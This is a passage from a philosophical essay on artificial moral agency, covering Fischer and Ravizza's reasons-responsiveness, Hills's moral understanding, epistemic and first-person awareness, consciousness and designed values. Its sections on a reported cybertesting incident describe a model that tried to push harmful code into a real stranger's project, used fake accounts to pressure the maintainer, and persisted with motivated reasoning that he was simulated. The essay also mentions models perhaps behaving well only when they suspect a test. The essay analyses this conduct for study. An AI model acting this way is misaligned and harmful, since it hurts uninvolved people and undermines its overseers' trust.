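Semler imagines Aleks choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would hurt nobody. Aleks is sensitive to the moral considerations if he notices that the injury matters morally. He recognises a moral reason if he takes the injury to count against the quick route. He needs regulative control to take the slower route. The first two abilities, which Fischer and Ravizza would both include under receptivity, can fail separately. Someone who knows that causing pain is a reason against an act may still fail to notice that anyone is in pain because they are poor at reading faces.

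An agent with all three abilities might still have little idea why the reasons matter. Semler's example is a person who gives each consideration the weight that a moral rulebook assigns to it. Semler therefore also requires moral understanding, and explains it using six abilities that Alison Hills set out in 2009. On this view, understanding why something is true means having the abilities listed below. The examples assume that overcharging a confused tourist is wrong because it exploits his ignorance.

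1. Follow somebody else's explanation of why it is wrong.
2. Explain in your own words why it is wrong.
3. Work out that it is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that it exploits his ignorance.
4. Draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, for example from the fact that a mechanic is charging a nervous driver for a repair the car does not need.
5. Supply the right explanation when told only that overcharging the tourist is wrong.
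6. Supply the right explanation in the similar case, when told only that the mechanic is acting wrongly.

Semler reports two objections to this kind of account. Paulina Sliwa objects that understanding is different from the ability to put it into words, since people sometimes know that an act is wrong without being able to say why. Others, including Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, require a much richer understanding, an embodied grasp of "the fabric of moral life". Semler replies that many people would fail to meet that standard. Whether an agent must also feel the force of a reason is part of the wider dispute about consciousness.

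Language models make the list look less demanding than it did in 2009. A model can fluently explain why it is wrong to cheat a tourist after training on thousands of similar explanations. Even the Table, the imaginary machine that looks up all its replies, could correctly answer any question designed to test the six abilities, but it would lack them because it would never draw one conclusion from another. The fourth and sixth abilities are the most useful for testing a real system, provided that the new case involves the same moral reason as the old one but is described in different words. Since all six abilities concern explaining or inferring, an agent could have them and still cheat the tourist, so moral understanding does not replace regulative control.

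### Whether a machine could make moral judgements

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argued that machines cannot act for moral reasons at all. Their first argument concerns moral judgement:

1. Nobody can turn morality into a complete set of rules that gives the right answer in every case without further judgement.
2. A machine can deliberate only by following rules that someone has programmed into it.
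3. So no machine can reproduce human moral judgement.

The first premise is plausible. "Keep your promises" has exceptions, and any list of those exceptions would have exceptions of its own. Someone must still judge whether a friend's bad cold is serious enough to justify missing a wedding.

The second premise fits older software better than language models, since developers do not write down how a language model should weigh a promise against an illness. Semler similarly replies that an artificial moral agent need not follow a moral rulebook and could deliberate much as people do. Purves and colleagues might answer that a trained model still runs an algorithm, so its weights are a very long set of rules. But those rules describe operations on numbers, not moral principles that somebody could consult for guidance. If they counted as a code of morality, so would a complete description of how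 a wise person's brain works, and the first premise would be false.

Their second argument is that even a machine that always chose correctly could not do so for the right reasons. It would be like a shopkeeper whose prices are always fair but who has never thought about fairness. According to Semler, two of the three defended this view again in 2017, with Brian Talbot, arguing that robots cannot act for reasons because they lack consciousness. Semler objects that this claim needs an explanation they do not give. If an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that belief and desire, it seems to have acted for a moral reason. Their argument therefore depends on whether machines can have beliefs and desires. Whether current systems have them is disputed, but that dispute gives no reason to think that no machine could ever act for a reason.

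### Relying on someone else's moral judgement

Suppose Colin, the clerk who looks after customer records, phones his sister whenever a moral question comes up at work, and always does what she tells him. She is wise, so he nearly always acts well. He even appears to respond to moral reasons, because if the facts had been different, she would have advised him differently and he would have done as she said. But if a customer asks why he refused to give her file to her ex-husband, he can only say that his sister told him to.

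Relying on a botanist to tell you which mushrooms are poisonous is fine, but relying on someone else for all your moral judgements seems worse, and Hills's list suggests why. Colin knows what is right, but he cannot explain why it is right or work out what to do in the next case. His sister deserves much of the credit for his good conduct.

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), raises this problem for machines. It describes a "moral decision machine" to show that artificial systems could in principle respond to moral reasons. Gudmunsen argues that this machine and many others would still not be responsible for what they did, because they would depend on moral deference, or taking one's moral judgements from somebody else. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that traditional artificial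 systems cannot meet both conditions.

One reply is that people who defer to others can still be to blame. If Colin's sister told him to taunt a bereaved customer and he did, we would not accept "she told me to" as an excuse, because we assume he can recognise cruelty without her help. A machine with no moral judgement of its own could not check the advice it received.

It is also unclear how much a language model defers to others. People learn most of their morality from others, starting in early childhood, but we do not say that an adult whose mother taught her to be kind defers to her mother whenever she is kind. She can apply what she learned to situations her mother never imagined, and can decide that her mother was wrong about some things. A model whose weights reflect human writing and graders' scores might resemble either her or Colin. Suppose a company's agent has written instructions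 to release account details to anyone who answers two security questions, and a caller answers both but mentions that he is trying to find a wife who has fled from him. An agent that released her address would be relying on a judgement that the people who wrote the policy never made. If it refused, and could give a reason that also applied to other cases, it would be hard to say whose judgement it was relying on.

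### What models judge and what they choose

Some experiments compare a model's moral judgements with its choices. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave language models short descriptions of two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has contributed to their own illness through heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or a poor diet. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They ran ten separate sessions for each version of the case and compared the models' answers with people's answers in an earlier study.

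People rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at an average of 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models rated it at 4.43. But most people would have given the kidney to the other patient, whereas the models usually chose to allocate it at random. Extended reasoning did not make the models' allocations more like people's. For most families of models it raised the ratings of responsibility, and if anything it moved the allocations further towards chance.

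The models' choices probably reflect a disagreement with most people about what counts as a reason, rather than Agent B's problem of recognising a reason and failing to act on it. A doctor can believe that a patient is to blame for drinking and also that blame should not influence who gets a kidney. When asked, the models called it unfair to allocate the organ according to past behaviour, so their choices fitted their stated opinions. They were also more sensitive than people to whether the patient had been able to find out about the risks, and attributed much less responsibility to one who had not. This is some evidence of receptivity to a morally relevant fact. It is weaker evidence about reactivity, because a model gives up nothing by choosing an option in a questionnaire, and the choice doesn't interfere with any other goal.

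### The attack that continued

A harder case arose in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. In its written reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

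If the model had believed that, it would have had the excuse of an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the incident with more information. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the growing record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed misleading terms such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated realistic replies to its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. They did 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels from no clarifications to all 16. In separate trials, they stopped at the same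 point and asked the model about its situation.

Once the summary contained about four of the clarifications, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Yet the attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications the model continued in all 25 runs. The researchers counted the model as continuing if it prepared, attempted or completed a harmful act. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

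In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the most natural description is that the model recognised a moral reason but did not react to it. The explicit prohibition supports this, because it apparently stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs, while the facts about the maintainer had stopped it in none. So whatever drove the attack could react to an instruction, which may be all the reactivity the moderate standard requires. The model also resembles the self-interested shopkeeper, since it mostly refrained when someone forbade the act but not when the only objection was that it would hurt somebody.

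But the recognition occurred in answers to direct questions, while the attacks occurred in the middle of a long task. Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the process that actually produced the act. A man might condemn drink-driving in the morning and not think about it when he drives home from the pub that night. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues studied, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions about its situation than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the process behind the attack may not have been receptive to this reason. The model would then be closer to Agent C than to Agent B, at least where people outside the task are concerned.

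On another reading, the model still believed while it was acting that everything was part of a test. It often said so in its reasoning. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a simulation, though many human programmers use such tools. It also argued that responsible designers would never set a task that required attacking a stranger, which assumes that the task did require it. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so a general lack of ability does not explain them.

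The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that it was shaped by what would allow the task to continue. A driver reasons similarly when he wants to get home and persuades himself that three glasses of wine have had no effect. He may sincerely believe this, but his belief is a poor excuse because he holds it only by mishandling his evidence. Calling the model's reasoning motivated does not establish that the model had motives in the sense that the driver does. The researchers think the bias was probably towards completing assigned tasks, and suspect that training favoured it, but their evidence is indirect.

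The third possibility is weakness of will, as in Davidson's case of the man who stays in bed although he thinks he should get up. Mythos 5 would have had to keep judging that it should not attack while it was attacking, and there is little sign of that in the record. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after each turn. As the task went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Its judgement moved towards its conduct instead of staying opposed to it.

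Weakness of will therefore fits worst of the three readings. The evidence best supports a combination of the other two: the model could recognise the moral reason when a question drew attention to it, but during the task it either did not recognise that reason or came to hold a convenient belief instead. This conclusion relies heavily on what the model wrote about itself, which may not reflect the processing that produced its actions. The gap between what models say when asked and what they do also depends partly on how the question is worded. In one comparison, six of the seven models often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The researchers found a clear gap in only three models when they simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

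### Newer models and reasons for holding back

The circumstances of the test do not fully explain the attack, since other models in the same position began it much less often. Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the record. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

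Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent with a hacking task could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's later models did so far less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but the models' written reasoning suggests that it held back for different reasons. When Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 did when it stopped. A model that leaves a stranger alone because it cannot open an email account has not shown that it was responding to a moral reason, and it might well attack if it could open one.

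The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have improved. Anthropic found that biased reasoning of this kind had declined across its released models, and it tentatively credits changes in training. But the models may also have behaved well because they thought someone was checking, as a shopkeeper might treat a tourist fairly if he suspected that the tourist was an inspector. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Doing so would require scenarios that a model cannot distinguish from its ordinary work, and in which the harm to a stranger is the only reason to stop.

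## Being aware of one's own action

If Mythos 5 took the maintainer for a simulated character, it did not know that it was attacking a real person. Such ignorance can be an excuse, because responsibility has an epistemic condition as well as a control condition. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller list four things that an agent must be aware of, or in a position to be aware of. Suppose Dana burns garden waste on a still afternoon, and the smoke gives her neighbour an asthma attack. To be blameworthy, she must have been aware of:

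- **the act:** she was lighting a bonfire;
- **its moral character:** it was wrong to light one there and then;
- **its consequences:** the smoke could make somebody ill;
- **a permissible alternative:** she could have taken the waste to the tip.

She need not have foreseen this particular attack, as long as she knew the smoke posed a significant risk to people nearby. Philosophers usually decide which consequences count by asking what a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen, a test borrowed from the law of negligence. To be blamed, she need only have been aware of one permissible alternative, and someone who does the right thing needn't have been aware of any. A driver who stops to help an injured cyclist deserves praise even if she never thought of driving on.

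The agent must also be aware of the act under the right description, unlike the man who did not know that the plank he was sawing was Smith's. Anscombe also gave the example of someone who, when asked why he is ringing a bell, is astonished to learn that he is. Many philosophers would say he is not responsible for the noise unless he is to blame for not knowing. He might not have noticed that a bell was ringing, or he might have heard it and assumed that somebody else was ringing it. The second kind of ignorance matters most for machines.

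### Knowing something without thinking about it

People rarely think about all this while they act. A driver whose mind is on an argument at work can still respond to traffic lights and other cars and get home safely. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller explain this using Neil Levy's account in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). Levy calls information "personally available" to an agent if she can easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and it is "online", meaning that it is helping to guide her behaviour.

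If responsibility required conscious attention to the risk, we could not blame a distracted driver who hits a cyclist, and people could escape blame by keeping an awkward fact out of their minds.

In the replayed cyberattack, Mythos 5 seems to have met only one of Levy's two requirements. When asked, it could retrieve the information that an attack would harm a real person, but there is little sign that this information was online during the task. On Levy's account, the model may therefore have failed the epistemic condition. That depends on how much influence information must have to count as online. Requiring it to change the decision would be too strict, because the condition would then excuse a thief who knows that his victim will go hungry and doesn't care.

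### Marta and the two robots

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that most of the epistemic condition poses no barrier of principle to machines:

1. A responsible agent must be aware of its act, the act's moral character, its consequences and, if the act is wrong, a permissible alternative.
2. This awareness consists of beliefs, or states like beliefs, that are available for reasoning and for guiding action.
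3. Nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having such states about consequences, alternatives and moral character.
4. Awareness of the act must also be first-person, or *de se*: the agent must be aware that it is itself performing the act.
5. Nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of what a system needs for first-person awareness.
6. Whether an artificial system could be responsible therefore depends on what the correct theory turns out to be.

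They defend the second and third steps with the naturalistic theories of representation that Goldstein and Levinstein also use. John Searle held that only conscious beings have genuine representations, but Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that few philosophers now agree. Share-trading software already predicts the results of buying and selling. They think that to represent moral character, a system needs only a function that assigns a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong" to each combination of act and circumstances, and that it could adjust this function in response to feedback.

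This is the least convincing part of the third step. A system could label thousands of acts "wrong" and understand the reasons no better than Colin did when he relied on his sister. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider a similar objection based on the work of Michael McKenna, who compares responsible action to conversation. On this view, an act carries moral meaning only if the agent can understand how its behaviour affects its moral relationships with others. They reply that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already hold an intelligible conversation. But the Table could do that too, and it understands nothing, so they also need evidence about how a system produces its replies.

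The fourth step rests on two examples. In the first, the authorities distribute a substance that changes the colour of a person's nose if they have COVID-19. Marta, who believes that infected people should stay at home, takes the substance and looks in the mirror, but the light in her room suddenly changes and she doesn't see that her nose has changed colour. As she sets off for the cinema, a neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19", but Marta does not realise that the neighbour means her. She now knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not what she would express by saying "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19", and without that knowledge she is not responsible.

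The second example adapts a thought experiment by David Lewis. Two robots, C3PO and R2D2, share surroundings. C3PO describes events out loud, while R2D2 only beeps. Both know every fact about the place that someone could write down in a book, including which robot is talking and which is beeping. But neither can work out from these facts which robot it is. Giving C3PO a name tag, or a variable reserved for itself, wouldn't help, because that would only add another fact of the same kind.

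A person in C3PO's position would surely know who she was. Some philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and François Recanati, therefore use conscious experience to explain first-person thought. If they are right, we cannot tell whether machines could be responsible until we know what makes a system conscious. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller note that this explains something mysterious by something even more mysterious. Sebastián has proposed that basic first-person states get their content from their role in self-maintenance, the activity by which a living thing keeps itself going. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself too.

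It also seems that C3PO could find out which robot it is by deciding to stop talking and noticing which voice falls silent. This would work only if C3PO already connected its decision with whichever robot carried it out. First-person awareness may therefore depend less on extra facts than on a link between what a system represents and what it controls.

### Whether first-person thought is special

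Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that first-person thought is special. The best-known case against them is John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn bag. He stopped only when he realised that he was the shopper. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can make this kind of mistake whenever they have two ways of thinking about the same thing. A woman who wants to catch the Leeds train may watch it leave because she doesn't realise that the train in front of her is the Leeds train, but this doesn't lead anyone to conclude that thoughts about trains are special.

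According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, if Cappelen and Dever are right, the common reluctance to treat machines as moral agents is unjustified. Cappelen and Dever have also argued, as Semler notes, that corporations can act without first-person states.

Marta still lacks something, even if it is nothing special, because the information that Marta is infected does not affect her decision to go to the cinema. The same problem could arise in the company that lost Ruth Adeyemi's records. Suppose several copies of one model work on its database and share a log. The copy that deleted her file reads in the log that "process 4471" deleted it, reports process 4471 to the staff, and then deletes another customer's file in the same way. It has read an accurate account of what it did, but the account does not change what it does next. If reading the entry instead led it to stop and restore the file,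 it would have at least the practical side of first-person awareness, which engineers could test for. On Cappelen and Dever's view, it would need nothing else, but on Peacocke's or Recanati's, it might also need experience.

### Words that the model did not choose

A language model's record of a conversation marks some text as the model's own replies, but anyone who controls the record can insert a reply the model never produced. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell inserted replies from their own. The result bears on Keshet's claim that such models cannot take their actions to be their own.

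Lindsey gave models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in their answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could get this right without any knowledge of its earlier states, by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To rule this out, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern for "bread". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's processing of the original sentence, before the planted word, leaving the text unchanged. With the pattern added, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up an explanation for having thought of it.

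Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching pattern significantly reduced how often Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word. Adding the pattern later, while the model was processing the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal states before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and smaller in many of the others.

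This is closer to knowing what one meant to do than to reading about it in a log. The experimenter could fool the models, but that doesn't count for much against this, since people are also easy to fool. Petter Johansson and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who had chosen between two photographs of faces often failed to notice when the experimenter handed them the one they had rejected, and then explained why they had preferred it.

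It is less clear what the model detected. Lindsey suggests that some part of it compares the word that appeared with the word that earlier processing had made likely. This comparison could detect that "bread" was unexpected without representing whose word it was. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect internal states with the Assistant, the character they learn to speak as, rather than with the user or anyone else in the text. If a model tracked everyone's likely words in the same way, the comparison would not show that it took any of them to be its own.

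In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a pattern, described as a "thought", into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials without one. The inserted patterns did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the detections were not simply due to a general tendency to say yes. But when Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the insertion.

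Lindsey used only one or a few wordings in each experiment, and models never encounter inserted patterns in training. The abilities may also be separate and narrow. Opus 4.1 was most sensitive to insertions about two-thirds of the way through its layers when reporting a thought, and just over halfway through when judging whether a word was its own. These experiments also concern single words. An agent that can recognize that it didn't choose the word "bread" might be unable to tell, 40 steps into a task, whether it had deleted a file.

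### A workspace without a self

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked more broadly at what a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for something like access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work largely separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them.

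For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, their method finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce it now or later. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, then averages the effects over 1,000 texts. Averaging separates what the model is generally ready to produce from what it is about to produce in a particular text.

Researchers asked a language model to think of a sport and name it. The pattern of internal activity for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "soccer", and when they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a sayable part, made up of patterns like these for words the model could say, and a much larger remainder. Swapping one concept's sayable part for another's put the new concept among the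 model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The model could also use the sayable patterns without writing the corresponding words. While copying out a sentence about a painting, it worked out 3² − 2 as instructed, and the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active.

Gurnee and colleagues found this workspace in a model that had only been through pretraining, where it favoured no particular point of view. Later training added the Assistant's point of view. After that training, if a user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, patterns for words such as "sorry" and "grief" became active while the model was still reading the message, whereas the pretrained model mostly activated them only once it was replying.

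The best evidence of self-monitoring came from another test with planted words. The researchers asked a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then made it appear to have chosen the one it liked less. The pattern for "BUT" became strongly active just after the planted choice. It was much weaker when the planted text gave somebody else an implausible preference or stated a false fact. Yet in 88% of cases the model then argued for the planted choice, so if the pattern was an objection, the model usually did not express it.

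The researchers also told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. It usually failed, and the pattern for "damn" became active in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the pretrained model. The researchers are more tentative about this result because they have not shown that the failure activated the pattern.

Their method also produces only a list of active words, without showing how the model combines them. If "assistant" and "delete" were both active, the model might be representing that it had deleted something, which would be awareness of its own act, or merely that a user wanted the Assistant to delete something.

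*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written by outside researchers at Anthropic's invitation, was broadly favourable. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. They pointed to an experiment in which researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French but continued it in Spanish. Information about the language was guiding its writing without being available for report. On Levy's account, an agent could not be responsible on the basis of such information alone.

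Dehaene and Naccache saw early signs of self-monitoring in the model, but they thought it probably had no sense of being the same self over time, because it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. A lasting self matters less for blame than for whether later punishment would make sense. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that someone can be blameworthy for an act even if they cease to exist immediately afterwards.

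Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long were more cautious. They accepted that some of the model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but were not convinced that these form a single workspace. The representations might become available through several unrelated mechanisms. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He took no position on whether the result amounts to a global workspace and doubted some of the finer details.

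### Whether awareness must be felt

None of this work shows that a model feels anything. In 1995, Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly like a human but has no experiences. It would pull its hand off a hot stove and complain without feeling pain.

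Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that responsibility requires access consciousness, and requires phenomenal consciousness only if first-person awareness turns out to depend on it. They cite a 2007 survey in which people attributed a lot of agency but little experience to God, and a lot of experience but little agency to frogs. The survey shows that people can separate agency from experience, but not that they are right to do so when they assign responsibility.

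Others think that a moral agent must be able to feel. Kenneth Himma argued in the 2009 paper *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that every standard requirement for moral agency, including the ability to deliberate and to understand moral rules, presupposes consciousness. Semler replies that beliefs, desires and intentions function without being felt. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing that doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker pen to write on the whiteboard without feeling a craving for it. Semler adds that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is distinct from the desire.

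A defender of Himma could answer that Kaitlyn and the teacher are both conscious, and that their unfelt states count as mental only because they belong to people who also have felt ones. Searle held a similar view. Semler's examples show that a conscious person can have unfelt beliefs. To show that a being with no experiences could have them, Semler also needs a theory such as functionalism, on which a belief is any state that plays the right causal role.

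Raffaele Rodogno (2016) argues that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without experiencing moral emotions. Rodogno compares an agent without such emotions to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light reflected by whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but would not grasp why some colours cheer people up or calm them down. Semler thinks it is too strict to say that she lacks the concept of red. She could learn that blue calms people, and even how it affects their brains. People also think about pain they do not feel whenever they consider someone else's. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that it is usually wrong to cause it.

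In 2021 Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies", arguing that because they cannot feel pleasure or pain, they cannot care about what they do to others, and so cannot be moved by moral reasons. Semler answers that feelings help people to notice moral reasons and act on them, but that other processes could do the same. If we discovered that a woman who had always adjusted her decisions to other people's needs had felt nothing while making them, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring those needs. Feelings such as fear and frustration can also lead people to act badly. An agent without feelings could still want others to do well, and it might have fewer selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

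Psychopaths do not clearly support Véliz's view. Elisa Aaltola argues that moral agency requires shared feeling, because psychopaths understand what others feel without sharing those feelings, whereas autistic people tend to have the opposite pattern. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly. If they are not moral agents, the reason could be that they also have trouble controlling and planning their conduct. Because psychopaths have this trouble as well as a lack of shared feeling, we cannot tell from the comparison which one matters.

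Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. Véliz claims only that an agent must have some idea of what pain and pleasure are like, not that it must have felt every kind of pain. Semler points out that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one, and that people know it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its suffering is like. But everyone in these examples has suffered in some way and may be drawing on that experience. Semler concedes that Semler's claim is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler also responds by asking why a little experience of pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

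That question is more pressing for some wrongs than for others. Someone probably doesn't need to have felt pain to understand why it is unfair to give a hospital bed to a donor's nephew. But a being that had never felt anything might know that torture is wrong only as a rule, which it could cite and apply to new cases without knowing what is so bad about being tortured. An artificial agent might therefore understand some kinds of wrongdoing well enough to be blamed for them, but not others.

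Semler also accepts that the argument will not persuade philosophers such as Strawson and Shoemaker, who put emotions at the centre of responsibility. On some of these views, an agent could know what it had done and why it was wrong, and still not be accountable because it could not feel guilt.

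## Whether a designed system's actions are its own

Some philosophers would deny that an artificial agent was responsible for its actions even if it had intentions, responded to moral reasons and knew what it was doing, because people built it and decided what it would want.

### The landmine and the worm

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argued that a computer can never be a moral agent by itself, although it is not morally neutral either. Johnson starts from a traditional account of action with five conditions:

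1. The agent has beliefs, desires and an "intending to act", which together give it a reason for acting.
2. It does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. Its internal states cause this behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

A program that sends the signal to turn off a life-support machine meets the last four conditions. Johnson thinks computers fail the first because they have no mental states, and that even if they had some, they would lack the intention to act, which comes from freedom. John and Jack might have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each might have a gun within reach, yet only John shoots her. Johnson attributes the difference to John's free choice, and admits that this kind of freedom is somewhat mysterious.

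Johnson holds that a computer's behaviour can have an aim, but that the aim comes from the people who design and use the computer, much as the meaning of a thermometer's reading does. Johnson gives the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, but someone designed the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns to do so more efficiently. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but that only means they took a risk. Keshet likewise concludes that responsibility for language models remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

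The landmine example gives a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it doesn't show that nothing else could be. If a gang leader teaches a teenager to steal, we can blame both. So Johnson's case against machines depends on the claim about freedom, which a compatibilist would reject. Johnson also concedes that some computers may not be deterministic, but replies that we cannot know whether they are free in the way people are. That is a reason to doubt that machines are moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never can be. Johnson adds that the worm program learns only in the way its programmer set up. Babies also learn in ways they did not choose, and the main difference is that the programmer had a purpose.

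### Values that somebody installed

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because products of engineering cannot be autonomous in the relevant sense. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have its values.

Mele supports this account with cases of manipulation. In one, Chuck is a murderer who worked for years to rid himself of pity. Sally is exceptionally kind. One night, while she sleeps, manipulators erase her values and give her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds nothing in herself that opposes the desire, and acts on it. That day, she has the same values as Chuck and acts on them as wholeheartedly as he does, but most people would blame only Chuck.

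Applied to robots, the argument runs:

1. An agent is responsible for an action only if the values behind it are the agent's own.
2. Values are not an agent's own if other people installed them in a way that bypassed its ability to assess and control them, and it cannot get rid of them.
3. Engineers install a robot's values in this way.
4. So the values behind a robot's actions are not its own.
5. So the robot is not responsible for what it does, whatever its other abilities.

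Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, defends a similar argument by comparing design to what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control. The victim of such control does what she wants, but a hidden controller has decided what she wants. Courtenage distinguishes this from limiting someone's options. Suppose X secretly ensures that Y can do only things that hurt Z. If Y wants to hurt Z anyway and chooses to empty Z's bank account, Y can still be blameworthy. But Y is not blameworthy if X makes Y unable to conceive of doing anything else. Courtenage thinks design affects a machine in the second way, because its makers want to be sure that it will pursue their goal.

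On this view, a machine cannot escape its design by choosing at random, since its designers decided that it would do so. It also cannot escape by rewriting its own program, because the original design governs the rewriting. However, Courtenage allows that a very general design might leave enough freedom for responsibility. An example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which must learn from people how to do it.

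The comparison with Sally is weaker than it looks, because part of what went wrong in her case is that the manipulators destroyed her kindness and gave her no chance to resist. Before training, a language model has no values to destroy, and it has no ability to assess values, so nobody can bypass that ability. The same is true of a newborn baby, whose first values also come from other people. Since Mele's condition excludes agents with a certain kind of past, it does not obviously exclude one with hardly any past.

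Sally's case is closer to that of a system that somebody tampers with later. An agent in charge of a company's customer records might protect them for months, until an engineer secretly retrains it one night to destroy them. If it was a responsible agent before the retraining, it has the same excuse as Sally for destroying the records.

### Professor Plum's four histories

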